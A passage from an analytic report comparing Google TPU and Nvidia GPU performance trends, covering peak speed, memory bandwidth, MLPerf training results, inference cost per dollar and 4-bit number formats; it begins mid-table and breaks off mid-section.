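| 2023 | v5p | 459 | | |
| 2024 | v6e | 918 | B200 | 2,250 |
| 2025 | | | B300 | 2,500 |

TPU speed rose 20-fold in the 7.0 years from the v2 to the v6e, and GPU speed rose 18-fold in the 6.7 years from the V100 to the B200. Both increases equal 54% a year. The V100 already had tensor cores, so the GPU figure doesn't include the gain from introducing them.

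The match is partly luck, because other choices of first and last chip give quite different rates:

| Chips compared | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to v6e | 20 times | 54% |
| TPU v2 to v5p | 10 times | 42% |
| TPU v3 to v6e | 7.5 times | 40% |
| TPU v3 to v5p | 3.7 times | 27% |
| V100 to B200 | 18 times | 54% |
| V100 to H100 | 7.9 times | 48% |
| V100 to B300 | 20 times | 44% |
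| A100 to B200 | 7.2 times | 67% |

The TPUs' rate of improvement is much higher if measured from the v2, because the v3 was 2.7 times as fast only a year later, and much lower if measured up to the v5p, because Google announced the v6e, with twice the speed, just five months after it. Nvidia's rate drops by ten percentage points if the B300 replaces the B200 as the end point, because Nvidia devoted the B300's improvements to 4-bit arithmetic. Dating the B200's release six months later would cut Nvidia's rate from 54% to 49%.

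The V100 GPU was 2.8 times as fast as the TPU v2, and the B200 GPU was still 2.5 times as fast as the TPU v6e. These comparisons do not suggest that TPUs were pulling ahead of GPUs by 2024.

### Chips announced since 2024

Google's next TPU, Ironwood, came out in 2025. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a full installation of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or about 4,600 teraFLOP/s per chip. This is an 8-bit speed, so the 16-bit speed should be about half, or 2,300 teraFLOP/s. That would be 2.5 times as fast as the v6e and almost as fast as Nvidia's B300.

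In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give their peak speeds only in 4-bit arithmetic:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | training | inference |
| Peak 4-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| External memory (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
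| On-chip memory (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |

Google Cloud advertises that a full 8t installation has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation. Its 9,600 chips reach 121 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the 8t's matrix unit, so each chip's 8-bit speed should be about 6,300 teraFLOP/s. In 8-bit arithmetic, one 8t chip is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as one Ironwood chip.

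If halving the bits from 16 to 8 also doubles the speed, the 8t reaches about 3,150 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis's estimates for Nvidia's Rubin work out at about 4,000 teraFLOP/s in 16 bits and 35,000 in 4 bits. These estimates extend the comparison to nine years:

| | 16-bit speed in 2017 | 16-bit speed in 2026 | Gain in 16-bit speed | 4-bit speed in 2026 | 4-bit speed relative to 16-bit speed in 2017 |
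|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to 8t | 45 | about 3,150 | 70 times | 12,600 | 280 times |
| V100 to Rubin | 125 | about 4,000 | 32 times | about 35,000 | 280 times |

In 16-bit arithmetic, TPUs have now improved faster than Nvidia's GPUs, by 61% a year against 47%. Most of the difference arose after 2024, when Nvidia focused on narrower number formats. If each chip is measured in its fastest format, both families became 280 times faster. By that measure, Rubin is 2.8 times as fast as the TPU 8t, the same ratio as between the V100 and the TPU v2.

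Whether TPUs are catching up with GPUs depends on the precision companies use to train their models. The gap has narrowed for companies that still train in 16 bits, where Rubin's lead is only about 1.3 times, but it hasn't changed since 2017 for those that can train in 4 bits. TPUs don't lead in peak speed per chip at either precision.

The 8t and 8i may not yet be available to most customers. In November 2026, Google Cloud still listed them as "coming soon".

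### Chip area, number of dies and power

A chip can also become faster by becoming bigger. Chipmakers cut silicon wafers into rectangles called dies, and the most advanced printing machines can't make a die larger than 858 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia nearly reached this limit in 2017 with the V100, which has an area of about 815 square millimetres. The H100 is about the same size. The B200 avoids the limit by joining two large dies in one package.

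| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Growth per year, V100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 990 | 2,250 | 54% |
| Number of dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Speed per die | 125 | 990 | 1,125 | 39% |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | |
| Speed per watt | 0.42 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 28% |

Measured per die, Nvidia's rate of improvement falls from 54% to 39% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 36% for AI chips in general. 16-bit speed per die rose only 14% between the H100 and the B200, so nearly all of the gain came from the second die. Chipmakers can keep adding dies for a while, but each one needs its own silicon and power, so this does little to reduce the cost of an operation.

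Speed per watt has grown more slowly still, at 28% a year since the V100, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 55% a year for the best GPUs since 2007, but that includes the one-off gains from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. The slower rate is probably the better guide to what Nvidia can achieve without another such gain.

Ironwood also has two compute dies, each with a 16-bit speed of about 1,150 teraFLOP/s, almost the same as the B200's 1,125. Speed per die grew by about 50% a year from the TPU v2 to Ironwood, faster than Nvidia's 39%, but the TPU v2 started with barely a third of the V100's speed. This looks like TPUs catching up with GPUs. If specialisation gave TPUs a permanently higher growth rate, they should have overtaken the B200 by now or be about to.

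A single generation could not settle that, and comparing chips per square millimetre would be better than comparing them per die. Nobody outside Google can make that comparison properly, because Google doesn't publish exact die areas for its recent TPUs.

Power figures are also incomplete. Google Cloud reports that the v6e has 4.7 times the peak speed of the v5e but is only 67% more energy efficient. If both figures refer to peak speed, the v6e draws about 2.8 times as much power as the v5e. Gupta and Mugazambi promise that the eighth generation will deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, but they don't name the number format. If they are comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the new generation with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, the new format could account for most of the gain.

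Packaging can easily distort a trend in chip speed. The TPU 8i Max, announced in November 2026, has double the computing speed, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the 8i because Google put two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. A chart of speed per package would show a doubling in seven months, although the speed of each chip stayed the same.

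### Other makers that started behind

AMD's record supports the idea that fast growth often comes from catching up. AMD's fastest data-centre GPU in 2017 had no matrix units, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. The speed of AMD's GPUs rose about 100-fold in those eight years, or 78% a year, well above the rate for TPUs.

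Much of AMD's gain came from adding matrix units, a one-time improvement that Nvidia had already made. Between the MI250X of 2021 and the MI325X of 2024, which both have matrix units, AMD's speed grew 52% a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. The newer MI355X draws 27% more power than Nvidia's B300, and its speed per watt is about 12% lower.

Amazon's specialised Trainium chips improved even faster, though over a shorter period. The first version, from 2022, reached 190 teraFLOP/s, and Trainium2 reached 670 teraFLOP/s in December 2024, an increase of 80% a year. Trainium2 was still slower than the H100, which had come out two years earlier.

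Meta's second accelerator was 3.5 times as fast as its first, released only eleven months earlier, which equals growth of about 300% a year. But two chips are too few to establish a trend, and the second was only 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's V100 GPU.

### Memory bandwidth

All these makers improved arithmetic faster than memory. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the memory bandwidth of machine-learning hardware grew 19% a year, doubling about every four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.4 years.

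Part of that growth was another one-off gain, from Nvidia's switch to high-bandwidth memory in 2016. The P100, which used the new memory, had a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, more than double the 333 that the best GPU with the older type had reached. High-bandwidth memory has since improved by 26.8% a year, about twice as fast as the older type, so the switch also raised the growth rate.

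Arithmetic speed has still grown much faster than memory bandwidth. The number of 16-bit operations that Nvidia's GPUs can do per byte of memory traffic has risen 32.5% a year. As a result, GPUs can use a shrinking share of their peak speed when generating text for a few users.

The most recent GPUs break this pattern, at least in 16 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which have up to 7.7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, can do about 292 operations per byte, almost the same as the H100's 295. Their 4-bit arithmetic has moved further ahead of memory, and the B300 can do about 1,800 4-bit operations per byte. Each 4-bit number takes up half a byte, so to run at full speed the chip has to use every number it loads about 900 times, compared with about 600 times for a 16-bit number.

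Google's TPUs have the same problem. The TPU 8t can do about 1,900 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, slightly more than the B300. The 8i has a lower peak speed than the 8t but a third more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the larger on-chip memory can hold more of the data a language model needs for each new word, so the chip spends less time waiting.

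This is an advantage of designing a chip for one purpose, and peak FLOP/s doesn't capture it. But it doesn't change how fast external memory improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues find similar memory sizes and bandwidths in the leading AMD and Nvidia GPUs because both companies use high-bandwidth memory. TPUs use it too, and the new models have bandwidths of 6.5 and 8.6 terabytes per second, compared with 7.7 for the B300.

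Memory also looks worse when price is included. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar has grown only 7.8% a year, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic. At those rates, bandwidth per dollar doubles in ten years, while arithmetic per dollar grows 31-fold. Users whose programs mostly wait for memory have therefore gained little from the faster arithmetic.

### The limits of small samples and missing prices

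Comparing two chips ignores all the others, so a line fitted through each family makes better use of the data. For chips up to 2024, such a line gives 43% a year for the five TPUs in the table above and 54% for the four Nvidia GPUs. With the newer chips, including the estimates for Ironwood, the 8t and Rubin, the order reverses:

| Chips from 2017 to 2026 | Number of chips | Fitted growth per year | 90% interval |
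|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs for training | 7 | 54% | 39–69% |
| Nvidia's leading GPUs | 6 | 48% | 41–56% |

The interval gives the range of growth rates that fit the data reasonably well, assuming the chips scatter randomly around a steady trend. The two ranges overlap almost completely. TPUs could be improving ten percentage points a year faster or slower than GPUs, and the difference would not be detectable in these data. But the data make a very large difference unlikely. If TPUs had doubled in speed every year since 2017, starting from the v2's 45 teraFLOP/s, the 8t would reach about 23,000 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, seven times its estimated speed.

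A somewhat larger sample would still give an imprecise estimate. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPU prices included 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which is equivalent to growth of 25% to 57% a year. The interval for all 470 GPUs in the study was much narrower, at 2.24 to 2.72 years. Google releases about one training chip every year or two, so it will take decades to reach even 26.

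Performance per dollar matters more than speed to anyone paying for a training run, but the evidence on it is weakest for TPUs. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance grew 62.3% a year, but launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew only 40.8%. They left out a third of the GPUs because they could not find prices for them, and large customers often negotiate their own prices. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. If inflation was 2.5% a year, performance per dollar grew about 44% a year in real terms.

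TPUs don't have even an approximate price history. Epoch AI's estimates rest on Google's rental prices on a single day, 3 July 2023, and on an assumed margin of 40%. If the true margin were 60%, the chip would cost a third less and its performance per dollar would be 50% higher. An old TPU's rental price in 2023 is also a poor guide to what it cost when it was new, so a growth rate based on such prices would mostly reflect how Google discounts its older chips.

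Better figures may come from Google's new customers. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) writes that nearly 100 customers now use TPUs and that some can install them in their own data centres. Deals for those installations require a price for the hardware itself, though the parties may well keep it secret.

For now, Google publishes only ratios. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that the 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training. The 8t's 4-bit speed is also 2.7 times Ironwood's 8-bit speed, which suggests that Google compared those two speeds and assumed a similar cost per chip. If so, a customer who trains in 8 bits on both chips would get only about 1.4 times the performance per dollar from the 8t.

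## Whether higher peak figures give faster and cheaper training

Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU has about 2.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of its predecessor, the B300 used in GB300 systems. In November 2026, Nvidia published training times for both on the same seven tests, and Vera Rubin was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU. Google's Ironwood chip has a third of the B300's highest peak speed, yet it trained a large language model about as fast per chip. Peak speed is an even worse guide to the cost of training, which also depends on the chip maker's profit margin.

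### How MLPerf Training works

These results come from MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Each test fixes the model, the data and the target accuracy, and measures the time taken to reach it. A number format that doubles the speed of every training step but requires twice as many steps therefore does not improve the result.

In the main category, the closed division, everyone has to train the same model in essentially the same way. Companies choose which tests to enter, which chips to use and how many, and the number of chips has a huge effect on the result. In June 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 GPUs. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker ASUS reported 84.85 on the same test. If that figure is also in minutes,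 ASUS took 42 times as long, presumably because it used far fewer GPUs.

Multiplying the number of chips by the minutes gives a fairer measure, but only for systems of similar size. These are GB300 results on the DeepSeek-V3 test from November 2026:

| GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |

Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs made training almost four times as fast, but going from 1,024 to 10,240 made it only 5.8 times as fast, so each GPU did 42% less useful work. As GPUs are added, each has less to compute in every training step, while the time spent exchanging results shrinks much less. Companies can give each GPU more work by processing more text per step, but the model then usually needs more text in total to reach the same performance.

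### From GB300 to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA (2026) compares the two generations at equal numbers of GPUs:

| Test | What the system trains | GPUs | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | large language model | 1,024 | 2.0 times |
| gpt-oss 20B | small language model | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | small language model | 72 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | small add-on to a finished language model | 72 | 1.5 times |
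| FLUX.1 | image generator | 72 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | language model learning to code by trial and error | 64 | 1.4 times |
| DLRMv4 | recommendation system | 128 | 1.4 times |

The gains will probably grow, because Nvidia has had more time to tune its software for the GB300 than for Vera Rubin. It has already rerun three of the tests on Vera Rubin with newer software and got shorter times, though these are not official results. The GB300 improved in the same way between June and November 2026, when the best time on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 2.02 to 1.38 minutes. Training was 46% faster with 25% more GPUs, so each GPU did about 17% more useful work per minute.

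Earlier rounds give two more comparisons between generations:

| Round | Chips compared | Gain in highest peak speed | Measured gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GB300 and the H100's generation | 7 times | over 4 times on Llama 3.1 405B |
| June 2026 | GB300 and GB200 | 1.4 times | up to 1.6 times |
| November 2026 | Vera Rubin and GB300 | 2.5 times | 1.4–2 times |

The sevenfold gain in the first row compares 4-bit speed with 8-bit speed, since the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. In the June figure, which comes from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the measured gain was larger than the gain in peak speed, probably partly because a B300 has 50% more memory than a B200. With more memory, each GPU can hold more of the model and exchange less data with other GPUs. A peak figure can therefore understate a chip's improvement as well as overstate it.

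Record times are less informative than these comparisons because they also reflect larger systems. In November 2025, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs. By June 2026, the record was 7.07 minutes, according to Nvidia's table of that round's fastest results, but that run used 8,192 GPUs. Total GPU time therefore rose from 51,200 to about 57,900 GPU-minutes.

Gains outside the benchmark seem to be similar. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the AI company Cohere trained three times as fast on the GB200, and that Thinking Machines Lab doubled its training speed by moving from the previous generation to the GB300. Another customer, Higgsfield, cut training time by 30%, making training 1.4 times as fast. Nvidia chose these examples to sell GPUs, so typical gains may be smaller.

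### Why training gains less than peak speed

Suppose Vera Rubin speeds up the matrix multiplications in a training run by its full factor of 2.5 and nothing else. If a share s of the GB300's time goes into everything else, the speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/2.5)

A speedup of 2 requires s to be 17%, and a speedup of 1.4 requires 52%. The true shares are probably larger, because Vera Rubin also does some of the other work faster.

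Part of that other work is arithmetic that tensor cores can't do. Between the matrix products, the GPU rescales values, applies simple functions to them and converts them into the narrow formats that tensor cores use. These steps involve few operations but take time, and their share of training time grows when the matrix products get faster. Some matrix products also stay in 16 bits to protect accuracy, and Vera Rubin's 16-bit peak is only about 1.6 times the GB300's.

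Memory speed limits other steps. When the GPU updates the model's weights, it reads and writes several numbers for each weight but does only a few operations on them. Recommendation systems spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables. But Nvidia announced memory bandwidth of about 22 terabytes per second for the Vera Rubin GPU, almost three times the B300's, so bandwidth is probably not the main reason for Vera Rubin's smaller gains.

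Communication between chips is a more likely limit for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, most of which are on other GPUs. Vera Rubin's links carry 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice as much as the GB300's. The measured speedup on this test, 8.03/4.14 = 1.94, is close to the twofold increase in link bandwidth. One would expect this if communication limited training speed, though it doesn't prove that it did.

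TPUs face the same limit. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a guide on Google's developer forum, covers training with each matrix split across several chips. Ironwood has to do about 11,500 operations for every byte it sends to another chip, or its arithmetic units will wait for data. With four chips, the model's inner layers must be more than 4 × 11,500 = 46,000 values wide. Llama 3 70B's are 28,672 wide, so its arithmetic would take only 62% as long as the communication. If Google doubled the chip's arithmetic speed but kept the same links, the required width would rise to 92,000 and Llama 3 70B would train no faster in this arrangement.

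Engineers can often avoid the problem by dividing the work differently. The guide recommends spreading the stored weights across chips and having each chip collect the weights it needs just before using them. A chip with a large enough batch can fetch the next weights while it is still computing. This works less well on very large systems, where each chip's share of the batch is small.

The coding test probably gained little for a different reason. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, the system runs and grades them, and the model learns from the grades. Writing text one token at a time makes poor use of fast arithmetic, and the programs run on CPUs.

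### Ironwood and the GB300

Google entered the November 2026 round with ten results. Four used Ironwood and six used Nvidia GPUs, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* (2026), a Chinese news report. On DeepSeek-V3, the largest entries were close in size:

| Chip | Number | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |

Since GPUs lose efficiency in larger systems, the GB300 would have needed fewer chip-minutes with only 8,192 GPUs. If its efficiency losses grow steadily between 1,024 and 10,240 GPUs, it would have taken about 1.64 minutes, 4% less than Ironwood, so the two chips are practically equally fast at this scale.

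Ironwood and the B300 also have nearly equal 8-bit peaks, at about 4,600 and 4,500 teraFLOP/s. According to xpu.pub, Ironwood needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The B300 reaches 14,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support. If the GB300 entry did some of its work in 4 bits, as Nvidia's language-model entries did in November 2025, its threefold lead in peak speed gave it hardly any lead in training speed.

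Nvidia probably does better in smaller systems, though. IT之家 reports that Ironwood kept 96% of its efficiency when Google scaled the test up to 4,096 chips. A small Ironwood system could match the 8,223 GPU-minutes of a small GB300 system only if Ironwood lost almost 40% of its efficiency in the single step from 4,096 to 8,192 chips. A loss of 10% seems more plausible. A small Ironwood system would then need about 12,000 chip-minutes, and the GB300 would be almost 1.5 times as fast per chip. Google's chips are apparently slower in small systems but lose less efficiency when thousands of them work together, which may matter more to a company that trains on tens of thousands of chips.

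Google's entry in the coding test used 640 Ironwood chips and took 18.02 minutes, or 11,533 chip-minutes. Nvidia's used 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs and took 10.44 minutes, or 10,691 chip-minutes. Ironwood therefore used only 8% more chip-minutes, although the Vera Rubin GPU's highest peak speed is 7.6 times Ironwood's. The gap was this small partly because Nvidia's system was larger. Google also ran program-writing and learning at the same time, so the chips assigned to learning waited less than 3% of the time. Its model solved 76.5% of the problems, above the target of 69%.

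Vera Rubin is a generation newer than Ironwood, and at equal scale it was almost twice as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. The right comparison for Vera Rubin is the TPU 8t, but Google had no result for that chip in this round.

### What a missing result shows

Only Nvidia's platform had results on all seven tests, and 80% of closed-division entries ran on it. Google submitted Ironwood results only for the two largest language models. This might mean that Ironwood does badly on the other tests, since companies prefer to publish flattering results.

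People have wrongly drawn that conclusion before. Kim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google left Ironwood out of an earlier 2026 round of MLPerf's inference tests and entered the older Trillium TPU (the v6e). A few months later, an outside test found Ironwood competitive with Blackwell at inference, and in November it matched the GB300 in large-scale training. Entering a test takes weeks of engineering, and a company that uses most of its chips itself gains less from the publicity than one that sells them.

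Missing results are some evidence about software. Nvidia completed all seven tests on a new chip in its first round, so a buyer can expect most kinds of model to run on it without much work. Nobody outside Google has comparable evidence for Ironwood on image generators or recommendation systems. The published TPU results are therefore a selection of good cases, and a fair average over all seven tests could be considerably worse.

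### Utilisation in long training runs

An MLPerf test covers only a tiny part of a real training run. The DeepSeek-V3 test uses about 137 GPU-hours in total on 1,024 GB300s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, on older and slower Nvidia chips, to train the original model.

Long training runs lose time to failures that rarely occur in a run of a few minutes. *谷歌AI基建主管谈* (张) reports an interview in which Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, dismissed peak FLOP/s as a figure for show. He prefers to measure goodput, the work that ends up in the finished model. With 100,000 accelerators, something is always broken. When one part of a synchronised run fails, the whole system may have to return to its last saved state and repeat all the work done since.

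Suppose a training run fails every three hours, saves its state every 20 minutes, and takes 8 minutes to restart. Each failure then loses an average of 18 minutes, 10 repeating work and 8 restarting, which is 10% of the three hours. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed between failures, the run averages only 36% overall. If the company doubles the number of chips, failures come about twice as often and the loss rises to 20%.

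Vahdat says failures have no single main cause. They come from links, chips, compilers and operating systems, and each new generation of hardware brings new ones. Google reduces the damage with optical switches that can replace a broken rack of TPUs with a spare within milliseconds. Vahdat has an interest in playing down peak speed, because Nvidia's GPUs have the higher peaks. But the argument applies to both companies, and it means better networks and software can raise training speed without changing the arithmetic circuits.

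### The InferenceX comparison

The best outside evidence on cost is about inference. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood on the firm's InferenceX benchmark. It found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

All three chips ran Qwen3.5 397B in 8-bit arithmetic and answered single questions. They used aggregated serving, in which the same chips read the prompt and write the answer. 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*, gives the figures for a service that sends each user 20 tokens per second. The last two rows below split Ironwood's advantage into speed and cost:

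| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Ironwood's advantage per dollar | | 1.50 times | 1.96 times |
| Part from higher speed | | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| Part from lower hourly cost | | 1.43 times | 1.87 times |

Ironwood was only 5% faster, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower hourly price. The B300 did especially badly because Nvidia focused its improvements on 4-bit arithmetic, which was not part of this test.

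SemiAnalysis calculates that a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300 when each user gets 100 tokens per second. If the hourly costs are the same as before, Ironwood is about 14% slower than the B200 at this setting and 18% slower than the B300, but its tokens still cost less because it costs less per hour.

Nvidia's GPUs did better under other conditions. The B200 was cheaper around a median response time of 30 seconds, and Nvidia keeps an advantage when its GPUs run in 4 bits. At medium response times, the GB300 led by about 30% per dollar when it used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, which Ironwood could not yet do well. SemiAnalysis expects better software to close that gap. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that many TPU customers had asked for tests with long, many-step tasks, because these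 account for a growing share of inference spending.

### Why inference results do not carry over to training

A chip that is cheap for inference isn't necessarily cheap for training, because training depends more on fast arithmetic and less on fast memory. Training also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, which takes up memory that inference doesn't need.

The networks between chips also affect training and inference differently. An inference service can run many separate copies of a model, each on a few chips, so a failure stops only one copy. In training, thousands of chips have to synchronize their new weights after every step, so the slowest chip delays all the others.

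Vera Rubin's training gains were 1.4 to 2 times per GPU, but Nvidia also announced more than ten times the GB300's inference throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports provisional results of 41,414 tokens per second at 101 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin system, or 410 per kilowatt, and 2,210 at 60 kilowatts for the GB300 system, or 37 per kilowatt. But Nvidia compared the systems at a minimum speed per user, a requirement that training does not have. The GB300 system could reach that speed only with few users, so it handled 48 requests at once while the Vera Rubin system handled 1,024.

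The training gains may be smaller per watt. Vera Rubin drew about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU in that test, and the GB300 drew 1.25. The GB300 was lightly loaded, so the difference in training is probably smaller. But if a Vera Rubin GPU drew 1.6 times as much power as a GB300 in training, the tests with gains of 1.4 or 1.5 times would show no improvement per watt.

Google's TPU 8t, built for training, and TPU 8i, built for inference, can do each other's job at reduced performance, according to 张's report. Google keeps its chips for about six years and can't predict that far ahead how much training and inference it will do. An idle specialised chip costs money whatever its peak speed, so even Google gives up some efficiency to keep its chips flexible.

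### A cheaper chip and a better chip

Google can use a chip at cost, while a company that buys a GPU also pays Nvidia's profit. A comparison of prices therefore mixes the quality of the design with the seller's margin. Here is an illustration with two equally fast chips that cost the same to manufacture:

| Cost per chip | Bought GPU | Own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
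| Seller's gross margin | $30,000 | – |
| Design | included in margin | $2,000 |
| Server, network, building and electricity | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $32,000 |

The margin is 75% of the GPU's price, close to what Nvidia reports across its whole business. The company with its own chip gets 1.9 times as much computing per dollar, although its chip is no better than the GPU. It would break even with a chip only 53% as fast as the GPU.

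This advantage depends on volume. The $2,000 per chip is based on an assumed design cost of $2 billion and volume of a million chips. At 100,000 chips, the design would cost $20,000 per chip, and the advantage would shrink to 1.2 times. Very few companies need enough chips to make their own design worthwhile, and those that do usually pay a design partner, who also takes a profit.

The InferenceX test roughly indicates Google's markup. At Google's internal cost, Ironwood's lead over the B200 at 20 tokens per second rises from 50% to 77%, and its lead over the B300 from 96% to 130%. Both changes imply that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 15% less to run than it costs an outside customer. These costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates, since neither Google nor Nvidia publishes them. Google's statements about how quickly TPUs pay for themselves can't replace these estimates, because Google now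 sells the chips and has the same reason as Nvidia to present them favourably.

Changing margins can also distort price-performance trends. If Nvidia's gross margin rose from 60% to 75% while its manufacturing cost stayed the same, the price would rise 1.6-fold. Spread over seven years, that increase would take about seven percentage points a year off the growth of GPU price-performance. A TPU used at cost would then seem to be improving faster even if both designs were improving at the same rate.

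A saving from lower margins helps whoever pays for a training run as much as one from better engineering, but it happens only once, and Nvidia can respond by lowering its prices. In the illustration, the GPU accounts for two-thirds of the total cost. For the B200 to match Ironwood's hourly cost, that total would have to fall by 30%, so Nvidia would have to lower the GPU's price from $40,000 to $22,000. Its gross margin would still be about 55%.

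## How much further number precision can fall

Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. Nvidia has already trained very large models mostly in 4 bits with a small loss in quality. The little evidence on training with fewer than 4 bits suggests that it isn't yet worthwhile.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their mantissas. It multiplies the mantissas much as in long multiplication, combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. The multiplier's area therefore grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, while memory traffic grows only in proportion to the total number of bits. The mantissa lengths below include the leading 1, which the formats don't store.

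| Format | Mantissa length | One-bit products per multiplication | Bits to store and move |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 32 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 16 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| FP8, finer version | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Going from FP32 to FP4 cuts the number of one-bit products by a factor of 144 but the data to move by only a factor of eight. In FP4 the multiplier is already so small that shrinking it further would save little. The chip also has to add up the products, and Nvidia's tensor cores do this in higher precision however narrow the inputs are.

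### Rounding a block of numbers to 4 bits

FP4 can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so a value of 0.001 would round to zero. To avoid this, the chip divides a small block of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding them, and multiplies by the same factor afterwards.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two formats of this kind. MXFP4, an industry standard, has blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, has blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor in FP8, which allows many values in between. The factor is the block's largest absolute value divided by 6, so the largest number lands on the largest FP4 value. (NVFP4 also has one scale factor for the whole matrix, which the example below leaves out.)

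Here are eight numbers, half of an NVFP4 block. The largest is 4.5, so the scale factor is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

| Original | Divided by 0.75 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied by 0.75 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| −3.2 | −4.27 | −4 | −3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 1.47 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.025 |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
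| −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The typical error (the root mean square) is about 6% of the typical size of the numbers. In FP8 it would be about 1%. MXFP4 would have to round the scale factor up to 1, so 4.5 would become 4 and the typical error would rise to 10%.

The scale factors take up space too. Eight extra bits for every 16 numbers make NVFP4 a 4.5-bit format in practice.

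One very large value in a block reduces the precision of the others. If the 4.5 were 45, the scale factor would be 7.5, and five of the eight numbers would round to zero because they are smaller than 1.875.

### How training in 4 bits works

Nvidia's 2025 recipe keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and uses 4-bit numbers only inside the large matrix products. One training step goes like this:

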